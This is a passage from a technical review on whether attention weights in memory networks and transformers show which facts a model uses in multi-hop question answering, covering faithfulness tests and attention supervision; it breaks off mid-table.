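According to the pictures' caption, the network learned to focus on the correct sentences for most question types. This is compatible with the chain scores of Kim and colleagues, which seem less optimistic. The pictures come from networks trained on 10,000 questions per type, ten times as many as Kim and colleagues used, and a single example per type can't show how often the network finds the right chain. With a chain accuracy of 46.8%, someone looking through test questions would need to check about two on average to find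 a perfect chain, and even at 1.4% they would need to check only about 71.

In the dynamic memory network's football example, the second pass misplaced some of its weight. Kumar and colleagues thought this made sense, because the weight fell on another place John had been. They may be right, but this is one mistake on one question. Someone could test the explanation by measuring how often misplaced weight falls on the same person's earlier locations and how often it falls on other sentences.

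Hudson and Manning (2018) relied on pictures to support a stronger claim in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*. Their MAC (memory, attention and composition) network answers questions about computer-generated images of coloured shapes from the CLEVR dataset. At each step, a control unit attends to words in the question, a read unit attends to regions of the image, and a write unit adds the result to memory. The network learned only from answers and reached 98.9% accuracy.

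In one of Hudson and Manning's pictures, the network attends to a green ball, then to the red cylinder on its left, ignoring other red objects, and finally to a yellow cylinder. They call this strong evidence of transitive reasoning, in which one object leads to the next. The picture is good evidence that attention can follow such a chain, but their section on interpretability doesn't measure how often it does. CLEVR would have made this measurement possible, because each question comes with a program that lists the operations needed to answer it. Running the program on the scene would identify the objects that each step should find.

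Comparing steps would still take some care. The main MAC network has twelve steps, more than many questions need, and one published example comes from a network with only three. The steps also may not match the parts of a question. In an example from *Found a Reason for me?*, a four-step MAC network attends to the word "What" at each of its first two steps.

Selvakumar, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Interpretability in Natural Language Question Answering*, adapted the MAC network to bAbI. They write that pictures of the network's attention let them track the "causal chain of reasoning", and illustrate this with questions such as what Jessica, a mouse, is afraid of. But in the caption of another picture, they acknowledge that the network's answer is right but the way it extracted the answer is "relatively opaque". They could have used bAbI's labels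 to count how many questions resembled each picture.

*Question-Aware Memory Network for Multi-hop Question Answering in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) illustrates its network's reasoning with one question, about the religious belief of an archduke's maternal grandfather. The attention moves in the right order, from "mother" to "father" to "religious belief". However, the picture shows attention on the words of the question, so it doesn't show whether the network retrieved the three facts it needed.

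Pictures would be more informative if the questions were chosen at random, but a few would still leave much uncertainty. If ten random pictures all show the right chain, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. When labels exist, scoring the whole test set is easy, and pictures can then show what typical successes and failures look like.

### What can reach the answer besides the chosen facts

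The scores so far rest on the assumption that attention to a sentence is attention to the fact it states. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the network's architecture, even if the chain is perfect.

The original memory network gives the strongest guarantee about what its answer module can read, because the module receives only the question and the picked sentences, each represented separately. If the network picks sentences 1 and 3 of the football story, the words of Mary's sentences can affect the answer only by changing which sentences it picks. The list of picked sentences, or trace, therefore contains everything from the story that the answer module could read. Checking whether the module used all of it requires a test that changes the facts.

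Both parts of this design matter, and later networks changed one or both:

| Network | What a sentence's vector can contain | How the network reads | Does the trace limit what reaches the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original memory network | that sentence | picks a few sentences | yes |
| End-to-end memory network | that sentence and its position | blends all the sentences | no |
| Dynamic memory network | that sentence and all earlier ones | weights the sentences with gates or a softmax | no |
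| DMN+ | that sentence and those on both sides | weights the sentences | no |

The end-to-end network keeps the sentences separate but reads a weighted sum of them. In the football story, the sentence about Mary going to the garden has a weight of only 0.10 at the second hop, but its effect on the answer also depends on its content vector. Suppose that, at full weight, the kitchen sentence would add 3 points to the score for "kitchen" and the garden sentence would add 25 points to the score for "garden". With weights of 0.76 and 0.10, they add 2.28 and 2.5 points, so the sentence with the lower weight has the larger effect. The binary CRF also reads a weighted sum, so sentences outside its better chains can still affect the answer.

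In the dynamic memory network, information can leak between sentences before attention is applied, because a recurrent network reads the story as one sequence of words. The vector for each sentence is the network's state at the end of that sentence, so it can include information from everything before it. By the end of "John went to the kitchen", the state may already record that John has the football. The network could then answer the football question by attending to sentence 3 alone, and a chain score would count the missing first fact as an error even though the answer had drawn on it.

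A perfect chain could mislead in the opposite way, because attention to sentence 3 might pass on information from Mary's earlier move. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar effect in experiments on film reviews. They believe that when the network makes fewer passes, its states have to hold more information about neighbouring words, which makes attention less focused.

Selvakumar and colleagues also encode the story with a recurrent network before applying attention. They conclude that bAbI questions don't seem to need more than two reasoning steps, even though one type needs three supporting facts. If two steps are enough for three facts, either one step reads several facts or the encoder has already combined some of them. In both cases, highlighting one sentence per step would miss part of the reasoning.

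The same problem affects images. The original MAC network divides an image into 196 regions, but a convolutional network has already mixed each region with its surroundings. When the attention map highlights a red cylinder, the MAC network may therefore also receive information about a ball beside it.

The MAC network has one useful restriction. The question can influence the memory only through attention weights and gates, so everything that enters the memory during the reasoning steps comes from the image. But the output unit also receives the question directly, so the network could still take a shortcut, such as answering "kitchen" from the question alone. Removing this connection hurts performance. Hudson and Manning report that including it improved results by 19.8% when they trained on a tenth of the data, and the output unit sometimes needs information that only the question supplies,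 such as whether to count objects or name a colour.

DMN+ has a similar trade-off. Passing information between sentences in both directions made its answers much more accurate, but it also lets attention to one sentence bring in information from anywhere in the story.

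## Testing whether the model uses the facts it attends to

After attention supervision, a match between attention and the labels is only weak evidence that a network uses the labelled facts. As an invented example, suppose that half of all networks use the labelled facts. After answer-only training, attention matches the labels in 80% of the networks that use the facts and 20% of those that don't, so a match raises the chance that a network uses them from 50% to 80%. After attention supervision, attention matches the labels in 98% and 90% of these groups respectively, so a match raises the chance only to 52%.

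Better evidence comes from changing the text or the attention and checking whether the answer changes. Several of these tests come from a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention explains a model's predictions.

### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains an answer, the words with the most weight should also matter most by other measures, and moving the weight to different words should change the answer. They trained networks with a single attention step over the words of a text, on tasks that included bAbI's questions with one, two and three supporting facts.

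They ranked the words by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used the gradient, which shows how much a small change to a word would change the answer. The other used how much the answer changed when each word was removed in turn. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| bAbI questions | Right answers, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, recurrent encoder | Attention and removal, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradient, each word encoded separately |
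|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 100% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Two facts | 65% | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| Three facts | 64% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The rankings agreed little when the network used a recurrent encoder, which mixes each word with its neighbours. They agreed much better when the network encoded each word separately, but that network was markedly worse at answering questions. The two-fact result is also hard to apply to memory networks because the network tested had only one attention step. It couldn't find John and then search again for where he went, and it got a third of the questions wrong.

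Jain and Wallace then kept each text the same and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times and also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while shifting no more than 5 percentage points of probability between answers. One of their bAbI stories reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. Very different weights changed the output for this story by only 0.003. They concluded that a picture of attention can't show that a model gave an answer because it attended to certain words, though they acknowledged that the model might never produce the altered weights itself.

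Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, centred their reply on that concession. They accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to overwriting the weights separately for each example, because this bypasses the part of the network that computes them. They note that the altered attention in the question-answering examples falls on another word of the right type. The bypassed part matters in the Sandra story, where "garden" appears in both sentences. The answer part can read the word from either sentence, but the network still had to use the question to choose Sandra's.

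A real alternative, they argued, must come from a whole network that has learned to attend differently and still makes the same predictions. They proposed four tests and ran them on tasks with two possible answers:

- **Even weights.** If a network does equally well when every word has the same weight, its attention has little to explain. On news articles, even weights lowered the F1 score only from 96.4 to 96.0. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, they lowered it from 77.5 to 70.6.
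- **Different starting values.** Eight networks trained from different random values show how much attention varies anyway. It varied a great deal on patients without diabetes, so finding different attention there means little.
- **Guiding a simpler network.** A network that reads each word separately receives the attention weights of the original. On film reviews it scored 90.5 with these weights, 88.8 when it learned its own and 86.3 with even weights.
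- **A trained adversary.** A second network learns to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible.

The adversary's results partly supported Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, its attention differed from the original model's by 0.405 on a measure with a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.014. But the attention weights of a more extreme adversary worked poorly in the simpler network, which scored only 70.0 with them.

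The papers also differ over what an explanation must do. If a very different set of attention weights gives the same output, Jain and Wallace treat that as evidence against the original weights as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can provide one explanation without being the only one. But they all agree that such alternatives are a problem if an explanation is supposed to identify which inputs were responsible for the output.

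The trained adversary resembles attention supervision because both add a loss that moves attention while the answers stay the same. If a network can learn to attend elsewhere with almost no change in its predictions, supervision might also move attention onto the labelled facts without making the network depend on them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note in *ERASER* that a model can even be trained to attend to innocuous inputs while relying on others.

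This may be harder to do in question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train the same kind of adversary on question-answering tasks and could not get it to attend differently, though this doesn't prove that no such network exists.

### Shuffling attention on bAbI

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that the evidence against attention came mostly from text classification and might not apply elsewhere. They altered the attention of networks trained on the same three types of bAbI question. Their networks answered far more questions correctly than Jain and Wallace's, and altering the attention greatly reduced accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

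| Attention weights | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 96.1 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Even in training and testing | 51.7 | 48.4 | 44.4 |
| Even in testing only | 32.7 | 35.4 | 30.7 |
| Shuffled in testing | 28.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 |

Shuffling the attention weights lowered a similar network's score on film reviews by only about 5 points. Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to attention's role in each task. When the input is a single text, attention acts as a gate that scales each word's contribution up or down, and the classifier can work without it. When the input is a question and a story, the attention weights depend on both.

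The bAbI result is strong evidence that these networks depend on their attention weights, but it doesn't show that they reason from the sentences with the most weight. In the network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the answer part receives only a weighted blend of the story, so the question can affect the answer only through the weights. Shuffling the weights therefore removes the question's influence as well as the choice of facts. An end-to-end memory network also passes the question vector directly to the answer part, so it might lose less accuracy when its weights are shuffled. The networks with equal weights throughout had no way to use the question and still got about half the answers right, which fits Kaushik and Lipton's finding that bAbI stories allow shortcuts that ignore the question.

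The dispute is unsettled, but it has changed what researchers measure. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested, and tests language models by moving attention and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, considers switching off attention heads the strongest available way to establish causes in neural networks. It credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with showing the value of this method, although none of their four tests switches off heads.

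### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each answer. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures of faithfulness, both based on removing text:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r alone)ⱼ

Here x is the full input, r is the selected text, j is the answer the model gives to the full input, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability of that answer. Comprehensiveness is high when removing the selected text makes j much less probable. Sufficiency is close to zero when j is about as probable given the selected text alone as given the full input, so a low score is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the direction of sufficiency, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

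Attention gives every word a weight but doesn't select any text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by weight and average the effects. They do the same with words ranked at random.

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention agreed with the human marks far better than a random ranking did, scoring 0.525 against 0.074 on a scale up to 1. But its comprehensiveness was only 0.010, compared with 0.000 for the random ranking. The model performed poorly on this task, which limits what the result can show. On MultiRC, whose questions need several sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for a random ranking. It was 0.213 for LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by trying altered inputs. LIME may have an advantage because the comprehensiveness measure also alters the input.

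The selected text r can be either the labelled facts or the most attended text. Removing the labelled facts tests whether the model depends on them, while removing the most attended text tests whether attention weights indicate what the model depends on. After successful supervision these are mostly the same sentences, but when they differ, it helps to remove each separately.

### Five tests

The football story from the beginning can illustrate a full procedure. John picks up the football (sentence 1), Mary goes to the office (sentence 2), John goes to the kitchen (sentence 3), and Mary goes to the garden (sentence 4).

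| Test | Change to the football story | What a model that uses the facts should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the labelled facts | Delete sentences 1 and 3 | Lose confidence in "kitchen" |
| Remove an equal amount of other text | Delete sentences 2 and 4 | Still answer "kitchen" |
| Keep only the labelled facts | Keep sentences 1 and 3 | Still answer "kitchen" |
| Alter the attention and leave the text | Move the weight off sentences 1 and 3 | Lose confidence, if it gets the facts through this attention |
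| Change a fact | John goes to the bathroom | Answer "bathroom" |

Deleting any two sentences might confuse the model, so the test should compare the effect of deleting the two supporting facts with the effect of deleting two other sentences. The useful measure is the difference between these effects. The control sentences should resemble the facts in length, position and content. For example, a sentence about Mary's moves is a fairer control than filler. In this four-line story, deleting the two other sentences is the same as keeping only the labelled facts, so the procedure needs longer stories.

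On bAbI, a model can easily pass a test that keeps only the labelled facts. With only sentences 1 and 3, "kitchen" is the only place mentioned, so a model can copy it without working out who has the football. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) found that small transformers trained to follow chains of stored records often copied the only remaining value when he hid the rest of a chain.

Changing a fact is more demanding because the model has to give a particular new answer. Each supporting fact should be changed separately. Changing sentence 3 so that John goes to the bathroom should change the answer to "bathroom". Changing sentence 1 so that Mary picks up the football should change it to "garden". A network that ignores sentence 1 can pass one of these tests but not both. Changing the room Mary goes to in sentence 2 is a control, because the answer should stay the same.

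A model can use a fact and still score zero for comprehensiveness if the story gives the same information twice. Allchin planted copies of the record that held the answer, and masking any one copy changed nothing. Removing all the copies together, or testing each copy on its own, avoids wrongly concluding that the model didn't use the fact.

Researchers can alter attention by setting chosen weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. At hop 2 in the football story, the weights were 0.10, 0.04, 0.76 and 0.10. Setting sentence 3's weight to zero changes the others to about 0.42, 0.17 and 0.42. Researchers can also replace the weights with equal weights or with the average pattern over a dataset. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), these two replacements gave the same result.

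Supervision makes it harder to build a matched control for attention. Sentence 3 has a weight of 0.76 and the other three share 0.24, so removing all the attention from the others would still remove less than removing it from sentence 3. It would be fairer to compare moving 0.2 off sentence 3 with moving 0.2 among the other sentences, though the effects will be smaller.

### When removing facts matters and altering attention doesn't

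Suppose someone uses attention supervision to train a network like DMN+, whose encoder passes information between sentences. At both hops, the labelled fact has the highest attention weight on 97% of test questions. The table shows invented average probabilities for 500 two-fact stories of ten sentences each.

| Test | Probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| Story unchanged | 0.92 |
| Labelled facts removed | 0.21 |
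| Two other sentences removed | 0.90 |
| Only the labelled facts kept | 0.89 |
| All attention moved off the labelled facts | 0.88 |

When John or Mary goes somewhere else and the right answer changes, the network gives the new answer a probability of 0.85.

Removing the labelled facts lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.21, a comprehensiveness of 0.71, whereas removing two other sentences lowers it by 0.02. The network therefore depends on the labelled facts far more than on other text. Sufficiency is 0.03, and the test with changed facts shows that the network uses the content of the sentences. But moving all the attention off the labelled facts lowers the score by only 0.04, so the network can get their content in another way. Its attention therefore identifies the right sentences but doesn't show how their information reaches the answer.

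The most likely explanation is that the encoder has copied the facts into the vectors of other sentences. A researcher can check this by keeping the labelled sentences' own vectors and giving every other sentence the vector it would have in a story without those facts. If the network now fails, it was relying on the copies. If it still answers correctly, it can get the facts from either the labelled sentences or the copies, and moving the attention blocked only the first source.

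An end-to-end memory network stores each sentence separately, so setting a sentence's attention weights to zero at every hop and rescaling the rest has the same effect as deleting the sentence, as long as the other sentences keep their positions. If the two tests give different results, either someone changed the weights at only some of the hops or the code contains a mistake.

Conversely, altering attention might change the answer even when removing the labelled facts does not. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) shows that later layers can use the pattern of the weights as information, in addition to the content the weights select. The answer may also change because the later layers receive a blend of facts unlike any in training.

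### Does deletion break the model?

Removal tests are commonly criticised for giving the model inputs unlike those it learned from. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, note that deleting words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, which can make the model behave irregularly. A large drop in confidence might then be due to the odd input rather than the loss of evidence.

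Removing text might change a model's answer only because it confuses the model in general. One way to check is to remove text in several ways and see whether the results agree. Kamp and colleagues found similar sufficiency scores in four language models whether they deleted words or masked them. Allchin blocked attention to a record at every layer, leaving all other words in position, and separately overwrote the record with filler. The two methods agreed on all 200 examples he checked. Masking the record that held the answer changed the answer on 98% of simple retrieval questions, while masking a random record never did, which is hard to explain by general confusion.

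The matched control only partly addresses the objection. Removing the supporting facts makes the question impossible to answer, while removing two distractors leaves an ordinary bAbI story. The network was not trained on unanswerable questions, so its confidence may also fall for that reason. Changing a fact avoids this problem, because the new story is as natural as the old one and has a right answer. It is the most convincing of the five tests when the data allow it. In bAbI, a simulator can produce the new story and its answer, but in ordinary text someone may have to rewrite several sentences to keep a passage consistent.

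Retraining a network on inputs without the facts would include such inputs in its training data, but it would also produce a different network, which may learn to answer from clues the original did not use. DeYoung and colleagues compute their measures on the original model.

Even with natural inputs, sufficiency is hard to interpret on its own. Kamp and colleagues found that it mainly reflects how much the unmarked text affects the prediction. On average, ModernBERT was more confident with the marked words alone than with the full text, whereas BERT was less confident. The same marked text can therefore get different scores from different models, so a score is most informative when compared with a control from the same model.

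### Altering attention in current language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have many attention heads in each of many layers, so information can take many routes. In *CAFE* (2025), a language model answered questions that needed two documents. Blocking the question's attention to one document lowered the model's score from about 60 to 48.0, and blocking its attention to the other lowered the score to 42.0. Blocking both lowered it to 29.5, about the same as with no documents. Blocking attention between the two documents had almost no effect. That model's answers therefore depended on the question's attention to the documents.

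A small drop in accuracy after blocking attention can be misleading, because information may reach the answer by other routes. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a model answered questions about images, and blocking the answer's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%. Information from the question could still reach the answer through the words between them. The drop measures only what direct attention adds to those routes, so it underestimates how much the model uses the question. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sets chosen weights to zero in every head of a layer, but ignores changes that the removed text would have caused in the text after it.

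Allchin's results show that attention can miss a fact the model needs. In his chain task, one record points to a second, the second points to a third, and the third holds the answer. He trained a small selector to imitate the model's attention at the point where it answers, then let the model read only the selected records. For one model, the selector always kept the first and third records but never the second, and only 37% of the answers were right. A selector trained on the labelled evidence kept all three, and accuracy was 99%. The model had followed the links in earlier layers, so its attention at the end showed only where it read the answer.

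A model can also attend to facts that don't determine the answer. Qwen2.5-3B, a language model from Alibaba, answered 99% of Allchin's questions about records that later sentences had updated. On 58% of the questions it answered correctly, it attended more to an outdated record than to the current one. Masking the current record changed its answer every time, and masking a random record never did. The outdated records are like John's earlier locations in a bAbI story. The model may have to attend to both the old and new locations before later layers can identify the current one.

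*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists three further checks for experiments that switch off whole heads: confirming what the code sets to zero, using a continuous measure that isn't already near its maximum or minimum, and comparing the chosen heads with matched controls on data that wasn't used to choose the heads. Answer accuracy on bAbI can fail the second check. If a network's score for the correct answer, "kitchen", falls from 10 points above the other answers to 1 point above them, its accuracy is still 100%.

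How researchers switch off a head also matters. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two methods: setting the head's output to zero and replacing it with an average from other inputs. The rest of the model keeps running in both cases, so restoring an effect this way doesn't prove that the chosen heads could produce it alone.

### Supervised and unsupervised attention compared

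Few studies test whether attention supervision makes a model rely more on the labelled evidence, and their results differ. *Attend to Evidence* used image regions as labels and found, with matched controls, that supervision increased reliance on them. By contrast, in one comparison on court cases, *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) found that a model trained under general constraints on which paragraphs to select was more faithful than one trained on "silver" labels, which are less reliable than expert ones. Label quality could explain the difference, since a model pushed towards the wrong paragraphs gains little from using them.

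DeYoung and colleagues tested supervision on a model with hard selection, in which one part picks words and another answers from those words alone. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, supervision raised the F1 agreement between the model's word choices and people's from 37.9 to 69.2, and the answer score from 90.3 to 91.7. The answering part could read only the picked words, so supervision changed what it read. On film reviews, agreement fell from 32.2 to 28.5.

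In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), human judges rated explanations from supervised attention above those from unsupervised attention. This is evidence that supervision makes explanations more convincing, but the judges could not see what the model had used.

None of these comparisons involves a memory network with several hops. Researchers could test one directly on bAbI with little compute by training the same network with and without the attention loss, from several random starts, and running the five tests on questions that both versions answer correctly. They should compare the two versions on the gap between each test and its control. In an invented example, removing the facts lowers the unsupervised network's probability for its answer by 0.55 and removing other text lowers it by 0.05, while the drops for the supervised network are 0.70 and 0.20. The supervised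 network has higher comprehensiveness, but the gap is 0.50 for both, so supervision has made the network more sensitive to missing text in general without making it more dependent on the facts.

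## Supervising attention inside transformers

A two-hop memory network produces two attention distributions per question, and each can have its own labelled sentence as a target. A transformer produces far more. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head computes a new distribution for every token. Training this attention on supporting facts therefore requires choosing which distributions to supervise.

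The items are different too. A transformer attends to tokens, so a label on "John went to the kitchen" has to cover several of them. An equal split gives "the" as large a share of the target as "kitchen". Some tokens also attract attention whatever the question is. The first tokens of a text often take a large share (researchers call them attention sinks), and so do the tokens just before the current one. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) leaves both groups out when it scores a head:

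score = attention on the supporting facts / attention on everything except sinks and nearby tokens

If a head puts 60% of its attention on the first token, 30% on nearby tokens and 6% on the supporting facts, its score is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, where 0.10 is the share of attention left after excluding the first token and nearby tokens. The raw weight of 0.06 would make it look as if the head put almost no attention on the facts.

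Information also has a way around every head. A layer adds its results to a token's vector and keeps what was already there:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ oₗₕ + fₗ

Here xₗ is the token's vector when it enters layer l, oₗₕ is what head h reads from other tokens, and fₗ is the output of a step that processes each token separately. If an earlier layer has brought "kitchen" into the vector, the residual path, which is the xₗ term, carries it past layer l regardless of where that layer's heads attend.

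The end-to-end memory network has a similar path, since u₂ = u₁ + o₁. A transformer also passes information between the story's sentences, as DMN+ does, and it does so at every layer.

### Heads that already follow a linking clue

Some heads attend to linking facts without any attention supervision. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, looked for such heads in Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. One of their questions requires identifying the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont. The linking fact is that Augusta was the eldest daughter of George II, Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont, but ordinary vector search kept returning documents about King George II of Great Britain.

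They scored each head by how much attention the question's tokens gave to the clue, using a sample of questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Few heads scored high, and most of those were in the middle-to-late layers. Clues taken from layer 23 of 36 (counting from zero) led to the right next document most often, and the last layer did clearly worse. Eight heads from layer 23 were enough. Adding more helped little on 2WikiMultiHopQA and somewhat lowered the success rate on MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

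Guided by these eight heads, their retriever found 87.1% of the supporting documents on MuSiQue, compared with 78.0% for ordinary search with the same model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 95.6% and 78.9%. The gain isn't due to attention alone, because the retriever also favours documents that share words with the clue. Song and colleagues treat attention as a useful search signal and don't claim that it explains how the model reasons.

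*MuDAF* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attention heads that pick out the necessary passages matter for answering. The researchers marked those passages by hand for 200 HotpotQA questions and scored every head of Llama-3.1-8B on how well its attention picked them out. Switching off heads from the top 50, about 5% of the total, made answers much worse on questions that need several documents. Switching off random heads, or heads identified by a simpler copying test, did less harm. The scores fell smoothly from the best heads to the worst, so the cut-off at 50 is arbitrary.

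### Which layer, which heads and which token

Attention supervision can build on heads like these or train all the heads of a layer together. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei) trained BERT to attend to words from human explanations. Liu and colleagues trained selected heads to attend to HotpotQA's supporting passages. *EASE-TTT* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted a model's attention separately for each test question. *Attend to Evidence* trained attention to image regions with a method called EASE, which is unrelated to EASE-TTT.

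| Study | Layer | Heads | Attention from | How the loss combines heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacey and colleagues | final | 3 of 12 | a special token used for the classification | a separate loss for each |
| Liu and colleagues | several | 8 | last token of the question | joins their vectors and compares once |
| Yuan and colleagues | 14 | all in the layer | last token of the question | averages their attention |
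| *Attend to Evidence* | two-thirds of the way up | all in the layer | up to 64 tokens of the response | averages their attention |

The way the loss combines heads determines which ones training changes most. Suppose the loss is minus the logarithm of the weight on one supporting fact, and head h gives that fact a weight of pₕ. If the loss uses the average weight over H heads, the push on head h's score for the fact is

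(pₕ / Σₖ pₖ)(1 − pₕ)

If each head has its own loss and training averages the losses, the push on head h is (1 − pₕ)/H, where pₕ is the head's weight on the supporting fact and H is the number of heads. For four heads with weights of 0.6, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, separate losses give a push of 0.10 on the first head and 0.25 on each of the others. Averaging the attention before computing the loss gives 0.36 and 0.03 instead. Averaging first therefore mostly strengthens the head that already attends to the fact, while separate losses push hardest on heads that may be needed for something else.

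This could be why selecting heads helps when each has its own loss. Stacey and colleagues supervised each head of BERT's final layer in turn, then tried different numbers together. Supervising all twelve improved accuracy, but supervising the best three improved it more. Liu and colleagues gained little from supervising more than eight heads, and training became unstable when they included every head in the model. Training was also more stable when they compared the eight heads' joined vectors than when they trained each head separately.

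For language models, the best layer to supervise seems to be somewhere from the middle to about two-thirds of the way up. *Attend to Evidence* reports average scores across three benchmarks of 78.6 when supervising a layer a quarter of the way up, 80.4 for the middle, 81.8 for two-thirds and 78.1 for the final layer. Training without attention supervision scored 79.6, so supervising the quarter-way or final layer was worse than not supervising attention at all. Song and colleagues' best layer was also about two-thirds of the way up, but both models come from the Qwen3 family, so this is weaker confirmation than the same result from two unrelated models.

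Yuan and colleagues also found that intermediate layers worked better than the earliest or the last. Their default, layer 14, is halfway up the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so layer 14 would be near the top, which might be one reason their method improved that model least.

Other work favours late layers. Stacey and colleagues got their best results from BERT's final layer, and *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025), which uses attention to retrieve facts without further training, takes it from the last quarter of layers. The best layer probably depends on the purpose. BERT's classifier acts directly on the final layer's output. In a language model, a fact that a token first attends to at the final layer cannot affect what that token attends to next, because no layers remain. Late layers may still be useful for identifying which facts the model has attended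 to.

The choice of token matters because the last token of the question has only one attention distribution per head, which must cover every supporting fact. That token can also attend only to earlier text, so Liu and colleagues' method works only when the question follows the passages. The tokens of a response could attend to different facts as the answer develops, but EASE gives them all the same target, with equal weight on each region, so it doesn't train the model to attend to one region before another. None of the four methods assigns the first fact to an earlier layer or token and the second to a later one, the way attention supervision assigns facts to successive hops in a memory network.

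### Noticing a fact and combining two

In their bAbI experiments, Yu and colleagues separated finding the facts from using them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to do the same for language models in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They gave five models questions with 18 documents, two of which were needed to answer, and varied where those two appeared. In one condition, they also named the two documents in the prompt and told the model to rely on them.

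When both documents were among the last six, naming them raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points, depending on the model. The models could evidently use documents they had otherwise overlooked. Accuracy also depended heavily on the document in the worse position. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly with both documents in the first third and 18.7% with both in the middle third. With one in each, it answered 21.5% correctly, which is below the average of those two rates.

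Naming the documents also makes the task easier by narrowing the model's choice from 18 documents to two. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper limit on how much accuracy the models lose by failing to notice evidence. They also measured attention in one model and found that it moved towards the named documents, mainly in deep layers. But they preferred examples where naming the documents had turned a wrong answer into a right one, so the measurement doesn't show how attention changes on a typical question.

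With only the two necessary documents, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.5% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with an average of 23.3% when 16 distractors were present. The scoring required an exact match, and looser scoring would add roughly 8 to 15 points. Even so, this model would probably still answer many questions wrong if it attended perfectly to the right documents.

Models that reason at length before answering may have less to gain. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode did at least as well with the distractors as with the two documents alone. On NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional news events, it wrote about six times as much as it did with thinking mode off. Such a model can check several documents in its written reasoning, so it doesn't need to find both at once.

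### Attention supervision on text

Stacey and colleagues ran an early large-scale test of attention supervision in a transformer. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed", a person had explained that a dog can't be sleeping while it swims, so the attention target was "dog", "sleeping" and "swims". About 550,000 training examples had such explanations.

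Averaged over 25 random starts, supervising attention raised BERT's accuracy from 89.77% to 90.17% on the main test set. The gain was 0.79 points on a harder subset and nearly a point on two test sets from another source. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on the main test set was only 0.1 points.

Supervision changed attention much more than accuracy. When three heads were supervised, the share of attention on nouns rose from 28% to 44%, while the share on punctuation fell from 14% to 8%. Agreement with the words people highlighted in the second sentence rose from an F1 score of 50 to 69. In the layer below, which had no attention loss, the share on the first sentence rose from 31% to 55%. This is possible because a loss on one layer also trains the layers beneath it.

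Stacey and colleagues also kept the loss but shuffled its targets within each sentence, so the labels no longer marked the right words. Accuracy fell to 89.50%, slightly below BERT without supervision. The gain from real labels therefore can't come simply from restricting attention.

*MuDAF* reports much larger gains, on harder questions. For each chosen head, the loss compares the last question token's query vector with the average key vector of each passage. (A head's attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key.) With τ as a scaling constant, the loss is

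−log [exp(sim(q, k₊)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, kⱼ)/τ)]

Here k₊ is the average key of the supporting passage, and the sum runs over all passages. The loss is cross-entropy with the whole target on the supporting passage. Because the keys are averaged, a passage with one highly relevant word and many irrelevant ones may score low.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average of six tests |
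|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46.8 | 50.5 | 28.9 | 37.8 |
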